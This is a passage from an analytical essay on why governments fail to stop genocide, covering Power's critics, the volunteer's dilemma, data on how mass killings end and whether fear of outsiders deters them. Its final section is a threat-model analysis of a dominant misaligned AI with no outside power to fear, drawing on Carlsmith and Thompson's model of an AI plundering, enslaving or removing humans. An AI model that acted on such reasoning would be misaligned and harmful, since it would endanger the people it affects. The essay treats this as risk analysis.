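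Power's main evidence that inaction was not a lapse is that responses were so alike under six presidents from Nixon to Clinton. Presidents took the public's silence for indifference, and knew that a failed intervention would hurt them while a distant genocide would not. Officials lower down learned which arguments their superiors wanted to hear. They called the killing two-sided or inevitable and dismissed colleagues who objected as emotional. They also said that any American action would be futile, would make things worse for the victims or would endanger some other interest. With these three arguments, officials could oppose genocide in general while opposing action against the one in progress. Power takes the three from the economist Albert Hirschman, who found them in many debates about reform.

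The difference between Bosnia and Rwanda supports Power's account. Two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch asked Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, how she could get the radio jammed and the peacekeepers reinforced. Power reports that Lake told her to make more noise because the phones were not ringing. No major American newspaper ran an editorial calling for intervention in Rwanda, and no official resigned over it. During the war in Bosnia, columnists regularly demanded action and, Power says, more officials resigned than over the Vietnam War. Clinton ordered bombing there in 1995, after Congress had made inaction politically riskier.

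Yet public pressure took more than three years to work in Bosnia, and an even larger movement over Darfur did not get Western troops sent. Siddharth Mohandas, reviewing Power's book in The American Prospect, doubted that public pressure could be relied on, because distant victims have no natural constituency in American politics. Power is right that public silence made inaction easy, but Darfur suggests that public pressure is not enough when the government responsible would fight back.

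### Hindsight, feasibility and harm

Kuperman's objection about hindsight is fair for the first days in Rwanda. In her exchange with him, Des Forges cited a CIA study from about three months before the genocide, with a forecast of half a million deaths if violence resumed. Kuperman replied that this was one of three scenarios in a low-level paper, the kind that rarely reaches a president, and that analysts routinely include a worst case to protect themselves. He added that, by Des Forges's figures, about 2,000 Tutsi civilians had died in some three years of civil war, or roughly 50 a month. That rate gave no reason to expect 250,000 deaths in the next month.

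Power also chose cases in which mass killing took place, so her book cannot show how often similar warnings proved wrong. Stephen Holmes, in the London Review of Books, complained that she comes close to treating anyone who claimed to be uncertain as a liar or an accomplice. But uncertainty cannot excuse American policy on Cambodia in 1978 or on Rwanda in May 1994, when the Security Council already knew of some 200,000 deaths, and it is an even weaker excuse for inaction over El Fasher.

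On feasibility, Mohandas argued that once killers are trying to eliminate a whole group, only military action is likely to stop them. Power had suggested that intervention could often require little sacrifice, and Mohandas wanted her to say how many American soldiers' lives it was worth. The New York Review of Books points out that the successes of the 1990s all involved strong Western forces and weak opponents. Barack Obama told a Darfur rally in 2006 that paralysis in the face of genocide was wrong. As president, he called Power, by then one of his officials, to complain about her arguments on Syria, saying "I can't answer in practical terms what we can do."

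This objection casts doubt on confident claims about armed rescue, but it is a much weaker defense of the refusal to take smaller measures, which make up a large part of Power's case. Kuperman himself said that his low estimates for Rwanda did not excuse anyone from trying, and he blamed a lack of will for the refusal to reinforce the peacekeepers before the genocide.

The most serious criticism is that interventions do harm. In an article for the LBJ School of Public Affairs, Kuperman argues that genocide often begins as a state's retaliation against a rebellion. If rebels expect outsiders to rescue them, they may take risks that get their own civilians killed. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take less care. Kuperman would refuse to help rebels unless the state has targeted civilians, and would offer rulers incentives to reform and a safe way out of office.

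Moral hazard is a real danger in a case like Kosovo, where Kuperman says the guerrillas deliberately provoked Serbian reprisals to win foreign support. The Jews of Europe and the Cambodians whom the Khmer Rouge worked to death had no rebellion for outsiders to encourage, so moral hazard has little bearing on their cases. It also does not explain why governments stayed out. In April 1994, officials in Washington worried about another Somalia and hardly about encouraging future rebels.

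Holmes saw another danger in Power's impatience with legal proof and with the UN. She argued that proof of an intent to exterminate usually comes only after most of the victims are dead, but he pointed out that acting sooner means using force on hearsay and circumstantial evidence. This problem arose in Libya in 2011, when Power, then on the National Security Council staff, warned Obama that Gaddafi's siege of Benghazi would be savage, though nobody could be sure that a massacre was coming. She still says she cannot see what else they could have done.

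Power opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Time quotes her requirement of "an immediate threat of large-scale loss of life", which she thought Iraq had met in 1988 but not in 2003. A later essay in American Affairs therefore goes too far in calling her approach to intervention solely permissive, and permissive only for American force. Her test would still have allowed the war in Libya, and it doesn't cover what the interveners must do afterwards.

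### The volunteer's dilemma

Power wrote about one government, but in most of these cases several could have acted. Each may hold back, hoping another will go first. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a simple game. The problem resembles what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility, in which witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help when others are present.

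Suppose that n states would each gain b if any of them stopped a massacre. A state that acts also loses c, which is less than b. One volunteer is enough, and all the states decide at the same time without consulting each other. If exactly one acts, no state has a reason to change its decision, but nothing in the game determines which state that should be. The only equilibrium that treats all the states alike is a mixed one, in which each holds back with the same probability, q.

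A state that acts gets b − c for certain. A state that holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so it can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). States will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n states hold back is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the burden of acting is half of what each state would gain, c/b is 0.5 and the results are as follows.

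| Number of states | Chance that a given state acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.42 |
| 15 | 5% | 0.48 |

A state on its own would always act, because b is greater than c. With two states, the chance of failure is one in four. With fifteen, the size of the Security Council, it is almost one in two, and it never goes above that however many states there are.

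In a large group, the chance that nobody acts is always close to c/b, the burden of acting divided by the benefit, so this ratio matters more than the number of states. With fifteen states, the chance is about 8 per cent if the burden is a tenth of the benefit and 89 per cent if it is nine-tenths. If c is greater than b, a state loses by acting even when it knows that no other state will, so none acts, however many there are.

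Real people volunteer more often than the formula predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, analysed the choices of 301 students in Mannheim, who played for small sums of money. When every player faced the same cost, equal to half the benefit, 39 per cent held back in pairs and 72 per cent in groups of five. At those rates, nobody would act in about 15 per cent of randomly matched pairs and 19 per cent of randomly matched groups of five, whereas the formula predicts 25 and 42 per cent. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of 3 to about 100 people and found that willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as groups grew. The formula therefore shows why a group can fail even though every member wants someone to act, but its percentages do not predict how often governments will act.

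The mixed equilibrium works especially badly when the players are unequal. If three people are watching someone drown and only one of them can swim, it predicts that the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in. Diekmann's students behaved more sensibly. When one player would lose 10 points by volunteering and the other would lose 50, for a benefit of 100, only 5 per cent of those who would lose 10 held back, compared with 81 per cent of those who would lose 50. But a smaller advantage did not help much in larger groups. Players who would lose 40 points when everyone else would lose 50 volunteered 67 per cent of the time in pairs and 30 per cent in groups of five.

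### Waiting for others, or not caring enough

A government that is waiting for someone else to act looks the same from outside as one that would never act. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, distinguished the two among students. All but one member of each group received a $10 bonus, and anyone who received it could give up part of it to help the one who had not. Some rushed to help, others were willing to help only as a last resort, and a third type refused even when nobody else could help. The share who refused grew from 21 to 40 per cent when the anonymous gift rose from $1 to $4.

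If a government stays out because it is waiting for others to act, it should welcome their offers, and it should act itself when it knows they will not. The United States did not welcome such offers over Rwanda, where American diplomats opposed even reinforcements from other countries. Barnett said "the sidelines were crowded" with countries that did not care, but that the United States also obstructed plans others proposed in May.

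Cambodia also looks like a case in which almost every outside power had more to lose than to gain by intervening. The United States had ruled out sending troops whatever other countries did, and only Vietnam had a reason to fight, because of its border war with Cambodia.

The second UN force for Rwanda looks more like a case of waiting for others to act, since the governments that voted for it mostly left others to supply the soldiers and vehicles. Governments probably did some waiting at Évian too, where each of the 32 could hope that the refugees would go elsewhere. In Darfur, Western governments let the African Union take the risks and often left it short of money, though none of them would have fought Sudan even if the African Union had stayed out.

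British officials asked Yale to publish its phone data about the Emirates. When the laboratory withheld the data, Britain did not publicly accuse the Emirates either, which suggests it was unwilling to do so even as a last resort. The case therefore seems not to be a perfect volunteer's dilemma, although one public accusation would have served every government that wanted to put pressure on the Emirates, and only the accuser would have faced Emirati anger.

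### Patrons, vetoes and other omissions

Every state in Diekmann's game would like the killing to stop, but in practice a patron of the killers may want it to continue, or at least want the killers to win, and can punish states that interfere. Britain had much to lose by acting over El Fasher, mainly because the Emirates could punish it. No player in the game has a veto, whereas Russia or China can block Security Council sanctions that every other member supports.

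An intervention usually needs more than one willing state. The second UN force for Rwanda needed a Security Council vote, soldiers from some countries and vehicles from another, so a single reluctant government could delay the others. But states that act together can share the cost, and if that makes the operation much cheaper for each of them, a large group may be more likely to act than a small one.

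Governments also watch each other before deciding whether to intervene. Power thinks other countries treat American silence as a signal to stay out, just as Diekmann's weaker players left the task to a much stronger partner. Leaving it to the strongest country works well if that country acts, but in April 1994 the United States was arguing for the withdrawal of UN peacekeepers from Rwanda.

Dantiki, in *Solving the Collective Action Problem*, also treats the interventions from Bosnia to East Timor as a problem of collective action, and proposes giving regional organisations more means and more reason to intervene. Neighbours often have more at stake, but they may still depend on distant governments for money, as the African Union did in Darfur.

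## How mass killings ended, and whether fear of outsiders prevented others

Foreign armies have ended very few of the largest mass killings since 1945. In most cases the perpetrators were still in power and stopped because they had achieved their aims or found other ways to pursue them. But these cases leave out any massacres that rulers decided against for fear of a foreign reaction, so outsiders may have had more effect than the endings suggest.

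### Three ways of ending

Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, studied all 43 cases since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians, and sorted the endings into three types. Under the coding rules on the Tufts University site, a mass killing begins in the first year with more than 5,000 civilian deaths and ends in the last such year, provided that the next two years fall below that threshold.

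| Ending | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | The perpetrators achieved their aims, often by eliminating what they saw as a threat | 16 (37%) |
| Strategic shift | The perpetrators kept their power and their goals but stopped relying on mass killing | 16 (37%) |
| Defeat | Foreign or domestic forces beat the perpetrators | 11 (26%) |

Foreign armed intervention was the main cause of only four endings, and three of those involved a change of regime. No neutral peacekeeping force ended any of the 43 mass killings. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* gives an average length of 3.9 years for killings that ended as planned and 7.3 years for the rest. Outsiders therefore had less time to react when the killers were succeeding.

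Outsiders who are unwilling to fight can have the most influence on strategic shifts, which have become more common in recent decades as fewer killings have ended as planned. Foreign governments can encourage a shift by giving perpetrators more to lose by killing or by strengthening moderates. But shifts also happen for mainly domestic reasons. *How Mass Atrocities End*, by de Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic, describes the Sudanese government's 1992 campaign in the Nuba Mountains, where party extremists wanted to remake Nuba society by force and army officers wanted only to contain a rebellion. The officers prevailed because the army was exhausted and many northern Sudanese disliked the campaign's excesses. A smaller but still brutal war followed.

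The coding rules also count an atrocity as ended when the government goes on to kill 4,000 civilians a year. Sorting the cases by type takes judgement. Conley and Hazlett identified nine that other researchers might reasonably have classified differently, which is enough to change the order of the three types.

Bellamy (2015), in *When states go bad*, found a similar pattern in mass killings by states since 1945. About half ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had accomplished their goals. He calls foreign armed intervention "extremely rare". His cases are probably much smaller on average, since his earlier list in *Mass Atrocities and Armed Conflict* (Bellamy 2011) includes the execution of 5,200 people in Albania. He concludes that outsiders should assume no foreign army will intervene and try to influence the perpetrators' incentives and internal divisions.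 That could mean negotiating to protect the killers' core interests, which he admits may feel immoral. Arming rebels may feel better but can produce a long civil war with more atrocities.

Even the successful invasions usually came late. De Waal and his colleagues say that most of the targeted killing in East Pakistan had stopped months before India invaded, partly because Pakistan's leaders were divided. The invasion ended the remaining killing and made it impossible for more to resume.

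Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) also counted much smaller killings in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*. They found 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which an organised armed force killed at least 25 civilians in a year in order to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group or make its members fear for its survival. They estimated that only about 30 of these episodes killed 50,000 people or more. They recorded how each episode ended but did not publish totals for each type of ending, so their paper does not test the proportions found by Bellamy and by Conley and Hazlett. It is more useful for studying killings that began but did not grow.

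### Killings that never enter the data

Suppose 100 rulers consider a mass killing and 50 drop the idea because they expect other governments to punish them. The other 50 go ahead, and foreign armies stop five. A researcher who studies only the killings that took place will find that outsiders stopped one in ten, although they prevented or stopped 55 out of 100. The researcher would find the same rate if only 50 rulers had considered killing and none had feared outsiders, so counting how mass killings ended cannot show whether fear of outsiders prevented others.

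A high threshold makes the problem worse because it excludes killings that outsiders cut short, such as those in Kosovo and East Timor in 1999, which are far too small for a list that starts at 50,000 deaths. Peacekeepers also appear more effective in smaller conflicts. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied African civil wars between 1991 and 2008 and found that armed groups killed fewer civilians where the UN had more troops and police.

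To measure prevention, researchers need to know how many crises could have led to genocide. Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five led to genocide or to politicide, the mass murder of a political group, and 91 did not. Countries that traded little with the rest of the world were at higher risk. This fits the idea that rulers fear losing foreign business, but a ruler who depends on export income also has reasons at home to avoid wrecking the economy.

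Most of the rulers in those 91 crises probably never considered extermination, so outsiders should not get credit for every genocide that did not happen. SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*, an essay written about three years into the Darfur war, objects to accounts that allow only two endings, a completed genocide or a foreign military intervention. Under that assumption, any massacre that stayed limited while foreign troops were nearby would count as a rescue.

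Butcher and his colleagues cite five places where outside action may have stopped a killing from growing: East Timor in 1999, Libya and Côte d'Ivoire in 2011, and the Central African Republic and South Sudan in 2013. Three of them passed the dataset's threshold for genocide or politicide, which is 1,000 deaths with evidence of intent. The other two were Libya, where the dataset attributes 168 deaths to the government, and Côte d'Ivoire, where it attributes 493. South Sudan is a doubtful success, since *How Mass Atrocities End*, a World Peace Foundation summary of case studies, says it is hard to identify any clear ending to the atrocities there.

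The dataset also shows that the share of ongoing episodes reaching the level of genocide or politicide has fallen since 1989. Outsiders may have become better at restraining killers after the Cold War, but the share could also have fallen because journalists now report more small massacres and governments have more reason to hide large ones. When Butcher and his colleagues allowed for wars, coups, wealth, population and type of government, they found no significant fall after the Cold War in the chance that a new genocide or politicide would begin. They estimated a rise, but the estimate was too uncertain to mean much.

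### Places where people feared worse

Case studies can give better evidence than counts of whether fear of outsiders prevented genocides. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), the political scientist Scott Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan with three other African countries that had several of the same warning signs but no genocide. Mali's army killed Tuareg and Arab civilians while fighting a rebellion in the early 1990s. Senegal has faced a separatist revolt in its southern region of Casamance since 1982. Côte d'Ivoire split in 2002 between a rebel north and a government-held south, after years in which politicians had questioned whether many northerners were truly Ivorian.

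Straus's main explanation is the idea of the nation that early leaders promoted. Hutu leaders in Rwanda and Arab leaders in Sudan treated the state as the property of one group, so in wartime their successors could easily see other groups as permanent enemies. Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Côte d'Ivoire and Léopold Senghor in Senegal presented their countries as home to many peoples. Later leaders who wanted a war against a whole ethnic group would have had to argue against that tradition. Figures from Butcher and his colleagues fit this account fairly well. They attribute 204 deaths to Mali's government in 1991 and do not list Senegal.

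Outside powers had little to do with restraint in Mali or Senegal. They mattered more in Côte d'Ivoire, where French troops and later UN peacekeepers separated the two armies. But Straus also points to the cocoa economy, which depended on immigrant workers and foreign buyers, and which a purge would have ruined. French soldiers, cocoa and Houphouët-Boigny's legacy all encouraged restraint, and nobody can say how much each contributed. They did not prevent a second crisis in 2010, when President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept his election defeat. About 3,000 people died before his rival's troops captured him in April 2011, after French and UN helicopters had attacked his heavy weapons.

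Supporters of R2P cite Kenya more often than any other example. On 30 December 2007 the electoral commission declared that President Mwai Kibaki had beaten Raila Odinga, whose supporters believed Kibaki had stolen the election. More than 1,100 people died over the next two months. In the Rift Valley, Kalenjin gangs drove out Kikuyu, members of Kibaki's ethnic group, and on New Year's Day attackers burned a church near Eldoret with Kikuyu families inside. Kikuyu gangs later took revenge, and the police shot hundreds of people.

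Kofi Annan, by then retired from the UN, arrived on 22 January to mediate for the African Union. Western governments threatened to withhold aid and to refuse visas to politicians who obstructed the talks. On 28 February Kibaki and Odinga agreed to share power, with Odinga as prime minister, and the violence largely stopped.

The Kenyan case is good evidence that mediation backed by threats can shorten a crisis, but much weaker evidence that outsiders averted a genocide. Butcher and his colleagues attribute 303 deaths to Kenya's government and 32 to the Mungiki, a Kikuyu gang, and place both at the bottom of their scale, with no evidence of a plan to destroy a group. Kenyan churches and businesses also wanted the violence to stop, and the deal gave both leaders high office. An article carried by Global Policy Forum argues that killers usually have political goals and will stop once they achieve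 them, and it lists Kenya among several places where a bargain ended massacres. Kenya's politicians did have such goals, but the organisers of the Rwandan genocide kept killing Tutsi while they were losing the war.

Nigeria is an older case in which the killing that people feared did not happen. During the war over Biafra, the breakaway south-east, some federal generals made openly genocidal statements. But when Biafra surrendered in January 1970, the killing stopped, and the government announced that there was "no victor, no vanquished". De Waal and his colleagues think this was mainly because the government was divided, and those who only wanted to reunite the country prevailed.

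| Crisis | Outside pressure | Restraint at home |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 1970 | Foreign observers during the war | Leaders who wanted only to reunite the country |
| Mali, early 1990s | Little | A tradition of a shared nation; a weak army |
| Senegal, from 1982 | Little | A tradition of a shared nation |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2002–11 | French troops, UN peacekeepers, threats of prosecution | Houphouët-Boigny's legacy; need for immigrant labour |
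| Kenya, 2007–08 | Mediation, threats over aid and visas | Churches and businesses; leaders willing to share power |

### Whether the International Criminal Court deters

The ICC opened in 2002 and had convicted fewer than a dozen people of atrocity crimes by the end of 2025. Kate Cronin-Furman, in *Managing Expectations* (2013), doubts that such a court can deter many leaders, because punishment is uncertain, distant and mild compared with what a ruler may suffer after losing a war. She thinks the court has a better chance of influencing commanders who merely tolerate their soldiers' crimes, because they have less to lose by stopping the crimes.

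Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). They examined deliberate killings of civilians in countries with a history of civil war. Governments tended to kill fewer civilians after joining the court, and the court's investigations also appeared to reduce killing. Among rebels, the effect was mostly limited to groups that wanted foreign recognition or support at home. Jo and Simmons tried to account for the possibility that less violent governments are more likely to join, but no statistical method can fully rule that out.

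Individual cases are hard to interpret. In November 2004, when Ivorian state media were inciting hatred, the UN's special adviser on genocide, Juan Méndez, warned that those responsible could face prosecution. The legal scholar Payam Akhavan credits the threat of prosecution with reducing the incitement, though the Security Council threatened sanctions at about the same time. The Council's referral of Darfur to the International Criminal Court came after violent deaths had fallen.

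In Kenya, the ICC's prosecutor charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who had been on opposite sides in the 2007 election, with organising the violence that followed it. The two men then became allies and won the 2013 election, which was mostly peaceful. Fear of the court may have helped prevent violence, but their alliance had also reconciled the Kikuyu and Kalenjin politicians whose followers had fought each other in the Rift Valley. Both prosecutions had collapsed by 2016.

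The threat of trial can also prolong mass killing. Daniel Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that it deters some leaders from committing atrocities, but gives those who have already committed them a reason to fight on, because comfortable exile is no longer safe. The article on Global Policy Forum goes further, claiming that the prospect of intervention and prosecution rules out compromise. That claim is too strong, since Kenya's leaders compromised while diplomats were discussing prosecutions, but the trade-off Krcmaric describes is real.

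### Whether hopes of rescue provoke killing

If Kuperman is right about moral hazard, outsiders cause some of the killing they are trying to prevent. His main evidence comes from the Balkans, where he interviewed former leaders of Bosnia's Muslims and Kosovo's Albanians. Bosnia's Muslim leaders went ahead with independence in 1992, although the Serbs threatened war and had far more weapons. Kuperman says the Muslim leaders did so because they expected Western countries to recognise and protect the new state. Kosovo's Albanians had relied on peaceful resistance for most of the 1990s. Guerrillas then began attacking Serbian police, and one of their leaders, Hashim Thaçi, later told the BBC that the guerrillas had known the attacks would bring retaliation against civilians.

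Bosnia fits the argument less well than Kosovo. Critics, including the political scientist Jon Western, replied that Kuperman had exaggerated how much hopes of intervention mattered. Western governments had not sent troops to stop the war in Croatia in 1991, which gave little reason to expect intervention in Bosnia, and remaining in a Yugoslavia dominated by Slobodan Milošević was also dangerous. Bellamy and Paul Williams, in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012), looked for a wider pattern and found no sign that growing acceptance of humanitarian intervention had caused more rebellions or more mass killing.

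Syria complicates their conclusion. In October 2011, a week after Gaddafi's death, Syrian demonstrators held a day of protest to demand a no-fly zone, so the intervention in Libya had evidently raised hopes of rescue. But Assad's forces had been shooting protesters since March, long before anyone could expect a rescue. Such hopes did not start the war in Darfur either, since the rebels there took up arms when hardly anyone abroad was paying attention.

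Arms and money may be more dangerous than promises. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, studied uprisings that sought to overthrow a government or break away from it. Governments intentionally killed 1,000 or more civilians in just under half of them, and the risk was higher when dissidents received material aid from abroad. Part of this link may exist because foreigners are more likely to help people who face an especially brutal government. The finding still supports Kuperman's advice to be careful about backing rebels, which Bellamy shares, but it does not show that fear of foreign punishment fails to restrain rulers. Foreign support for dissidents can raise the risk of mass killing while fear of punishment lowers it, and the balance depends on whether outsiders threaten the killers or encourage their opponents.

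### Restraint at home

A ruler may spare people because he needs them. Hoeffler's *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* surveys statistical studies of mass killing and concludes that governments and rebels who depend on civilians for resources are less likely to massacre them. Farmers, for example, grow an army's food and pay the taxes that fund it. People lose this protection when they are no longer needed. German officials kept the Łódź ghetto running until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland, because its workshops supplied the army. They then sent most of the remaining inhabitants to their deaths.

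Rulers also need people to do the killing. Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that fear that their soldiers will change sides may deter leaders from ordering a massacre, particularly of unarmed crowds. In north-west Somalia, mutinies helped to end Siad Barre's 1988 campaign against the Isaaq clans. According to de Waal and his colleagues, some units rebelled because the regime had excluded them from power, not for humanitarian reasons. The government then collapsed, and clan militias carried out new massacres.

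Public opinion in the perpetrator's own country can also matter. In October 1904 General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops in German South West Africa, now Namibia, to shoot any Herero they found in the colony. SSRC's essay highlights the outcry in Germany, and Berlin cancelled the order that December. The army then put the survivors in camps, where about half the prisoners died.

Outsiders can strengthen or weaken these domestic restraints. Foreign threats worked on Horthy in 1944 partly because the deportations depended on Hungarian gendarmes whom he could withdraw. By contrast, Hoeffler finds that foreign funding and natural resources make armed groups less dependent on civilians and so less restrained from killing them. The RSF had gold and, by most accounts, Emirati weapons, and needed very little from the people of El Fasher. Cutting off a foreign patron's support may therefore reduce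 a group's supply of weapons and also force it to rely again on the population it is attacking.

### How large the hidden effect could be

The data on endings put rough limits on how many mass killings outsiders helped to end. Of the 43 that Conley and Hazlett studied, 16 ended as planned, so outsiders could have helped to end at most 27. Foreign armies were the main cause of four endings. The limits for prevention are much wider. If fear of outsiders explained every crisis in Harff's study that did not escalate, it would have prevented 91 genocides or politicides in about four decades. That is not believable, because so many of those crises had sufficient domestic causes of restraint. It is also hard to accept that this fear had no effect, because foreign pressure got Indonesia to admit troops to East Timor.

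Outside pressure seems to have the most effect on leaders who want something other than the destruction of their victims. According to Peace Science Digest, Michael Broache and Cronin-Furman found that public criticism by Amnesty International appeared to make killing less severe when the victims were political opponents, but not when they were chosen for their ethnic identity. A government that kills its opponents can improve its reputation by stopping, but one that regards a whole people as a mortal threat will care much less about its reputation.

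Pressure may also limit the size of a killing without preventing it. The World Peace Foundation's case studies describe leaders who responded to foreign disapproval by working out how much violence other governments would tolerate and how much violence they needed to stay in power. Indonesia faced far less foreign attention over Papua than it had over East Timor, and in Papua it combined cultural concessions, crackdowns and attempts to buy off the local elite. If many governments behave this way, fear of outsiders has saved many lives, but smaller massacres still happen regularly and no foreign army will respond to them.

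Fear of foreign punishment could help explain why a smaller share of episodes now become genocides, but so could democratisation, economic growth and the end of superpower support for many dictators. To settle the matter, historians would need evidence of what rulers had planned and why they changed their minds. They have found very few clear cases of a ruler who prepared a mass killing and then cancelled it for fear of foreign punishment. Such rulers would have had good reason to destroy the plans, so the shortage of known cases does not prove that the deterrent effect is small.

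## Whether a dominant AI would escape a restraint that human killers faced

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry about a dominant AI, a system or group of systems acting as one that no human or machine rival could defeat or punish. No such AI exists, and no human perpetrator of mass killing has held such a position. The Nazis, the Khmer Rouge and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide all had armed enemies, who eventually drove them from power. The danger would come from a dominant AI that was also misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with those of the people it affected.

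One argument that such an AI would be more dangerous than human killers runs as follows:

1. Rulers who consider a mass killing have to reckon with outside powers that might invade, impose sanctions or put them on trial.
2. Fear of these consequences has led some rulers to hold back and others to stop early.
3. A dominant AI would have no outside power to fear.
4. A dominant AI would therefore be likelier to kill than a human ruler with the same goals.

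The conclusion compares two killers who want the same thing, so it does not show how likely a misaligned AI is to want anyone dead. It also assumes that the AI is dominant. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the debate about AI risk, attributes to four speakers the argument that humans could not control, negotiate with or contest a far more capable AI. Other accounts of the danger do not require a single dominant system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers many AIs whose separate grabs for power add up to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5 per cent and later raised it to more than 10 per cent. In that scenario the AIs might still have reason to fear one another.

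### How much the loss of outsiders would matter

One objection is that outside powers rarely stopped genocides, so a dominant AI with no outside powers to fear would be only slightly freer to kill than human killers were.

The strength of this objection depends on the share of mass killings that outsiders avert. Suppose N mass killings would occur if rulers had nothing to fear from abroad, and outsiders avert a share r of them. Then N(1 − r) still occur. Removing outsiders would raise the number to N, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − r).

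| Share averted (r) | Killings that still occur, out of 100 | Increase if outsiders disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 1.05 times |
| 0.25 | 75 | 1.33 times |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 times |

If r is 0.05, the objection is right and removing outside restraint adds few mass killings, but if r is 0.5, their number doubles. Nobody knows the true value, because lists of mass killings leave out the ones that rulers decided against. Even if fear of outsiders explained every crisis in Harff's study that did not escalate, r would be 0.72 and there would be 3.6 times as many mass killings without it. For human rulers, losing outside restraint could matter a good deal but would probably not multiply mass killings tenfold.

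The same factor applies to a single ruler's decision. If a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of ordering a massacre while outsiders are watching, and r is 0.5, the chance without them is 20 per cent. There is no historical starting figure for an AI.

The calculation also leaves out massacres that outsiders cut short. If outsiders prevent a quarter of massacres and reduce deaths in the rest by a fifth, removing outsiders would multiply total deaths by 1/(0.75 × 0.8), or about 1.67.

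A dominant AI would also escape enemies who fight mainly for reasons other than rescue. India, Vietnam and Tanzania fought mainly for their own interests, and the Allies defeated Germany without making rescue a war aim, but their victories ended the killing. Domestic rebels have also ended mass killings by winning. An AI that nobody could defeat would face none of these enemies, so counting only the killings that third parties prevented or stopped understates its freedom.

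The best reply to the objection is that some victims of past genocides could flee abroad. Bengalis could escape into India in 1971, and an army of Tutsi exiles ended the Rwandan genocide. A worldwide killing would leave people nowhere to go and no exiles to return. The formula omits this difference because it counts a massacre as one killing whether or not anyone survives. Even if r is tiny, a worldwide killing would be far worse than the historical cases because there would be no refuge.

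### An AI that lives off human work

A dominant AI would face no outside powers, so something else would have to restrain it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that the AI's own greed might. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it.

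He then weakens the humans' position in stages. The AI buys its zinc as long as governments can punish theft and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less. The AI then does better by taking only part of what they produce, so that they stay.

If there is only one AI and nowhere to go, it still has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in its subjects. A bandit passing through takes everything, whereas a ruler who expects to stay does better by taxing people, because they stop producing if they lose it all. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

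- humans cannot impose credible sanctions;
- humans have no way to leave;
- the AI is myopic, meaning that it cares little about the future.

A dominant AI meets the conditions on sanctions and escape by definition, so in this model people's safety depends on its patience. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything this year, s what it can take from impoverished people in each later year, and T what it gets every year by taxing them. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. It prefers taxing to stealing if

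δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose the AI could steal 100 tonnes now and 10 in each later year, or tax people 40 tonnes every year. It would choose taxes if it valued a tonne next year at least two-thirds as much as a tonne this year (δ ≥ 2/3). Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be copied. He warns that developers who build short-sighted AIs to make them safer may instead give them a reason to plunder.

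This is a modest kind of safety, because he accepts that the AI might enslave people and give them food, education and medical care only as far as this raised their output. Human rulers have not always shown even that much restraint. The Khmer Rouge worked and starved to death many of the people who grew Cambodia's rice. A very capable AI would presumably calculate better than Pol Pot did, but the case shows that rulers can destroy the workforce they depend on.

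The larger weakness is that the model makes people the only source of zinc. Suppose the AI could clear them off the land and use robots to mine 50 tonnes a year, more than the 40 it gets in taxes. With s replaced by 50, the formula requires δ to be at least 1.2, which is impossible, so even a perfectly patient AI would get rid of the people. If the robots yielded 30 tonnes, the AI would keep taxing people only if δ were at least 0.86. A patient AI would therefore keep people only while their work was worth more to it than whatever could replace them.

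Thompson answers with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The AI might be the better miner but leave the zinc to humans because it has more valuable uses for its computing power. This is a good reason to expect human work to keep some value, but it does not show that the work would be worth more than the land, food and energy that people need, all of which a dominant AI could take for itself.

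He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything from people. They could then produce just enough for themselves and make more only if the AI paid in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. He adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The idea fits a world of many AIs with insecure claims better than it fits a dominant AI, which would have a lasting hold on people and could force them to work. None of these models covers an AI that gains from the killing itself, for instance because people might one day be able to switch it off.

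### An AI that needs nothing from people

A self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, as Thompson concedes, but it might harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goals. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find something to offer. But however hard they tried, they would fail if they had nothing the AI wanted.

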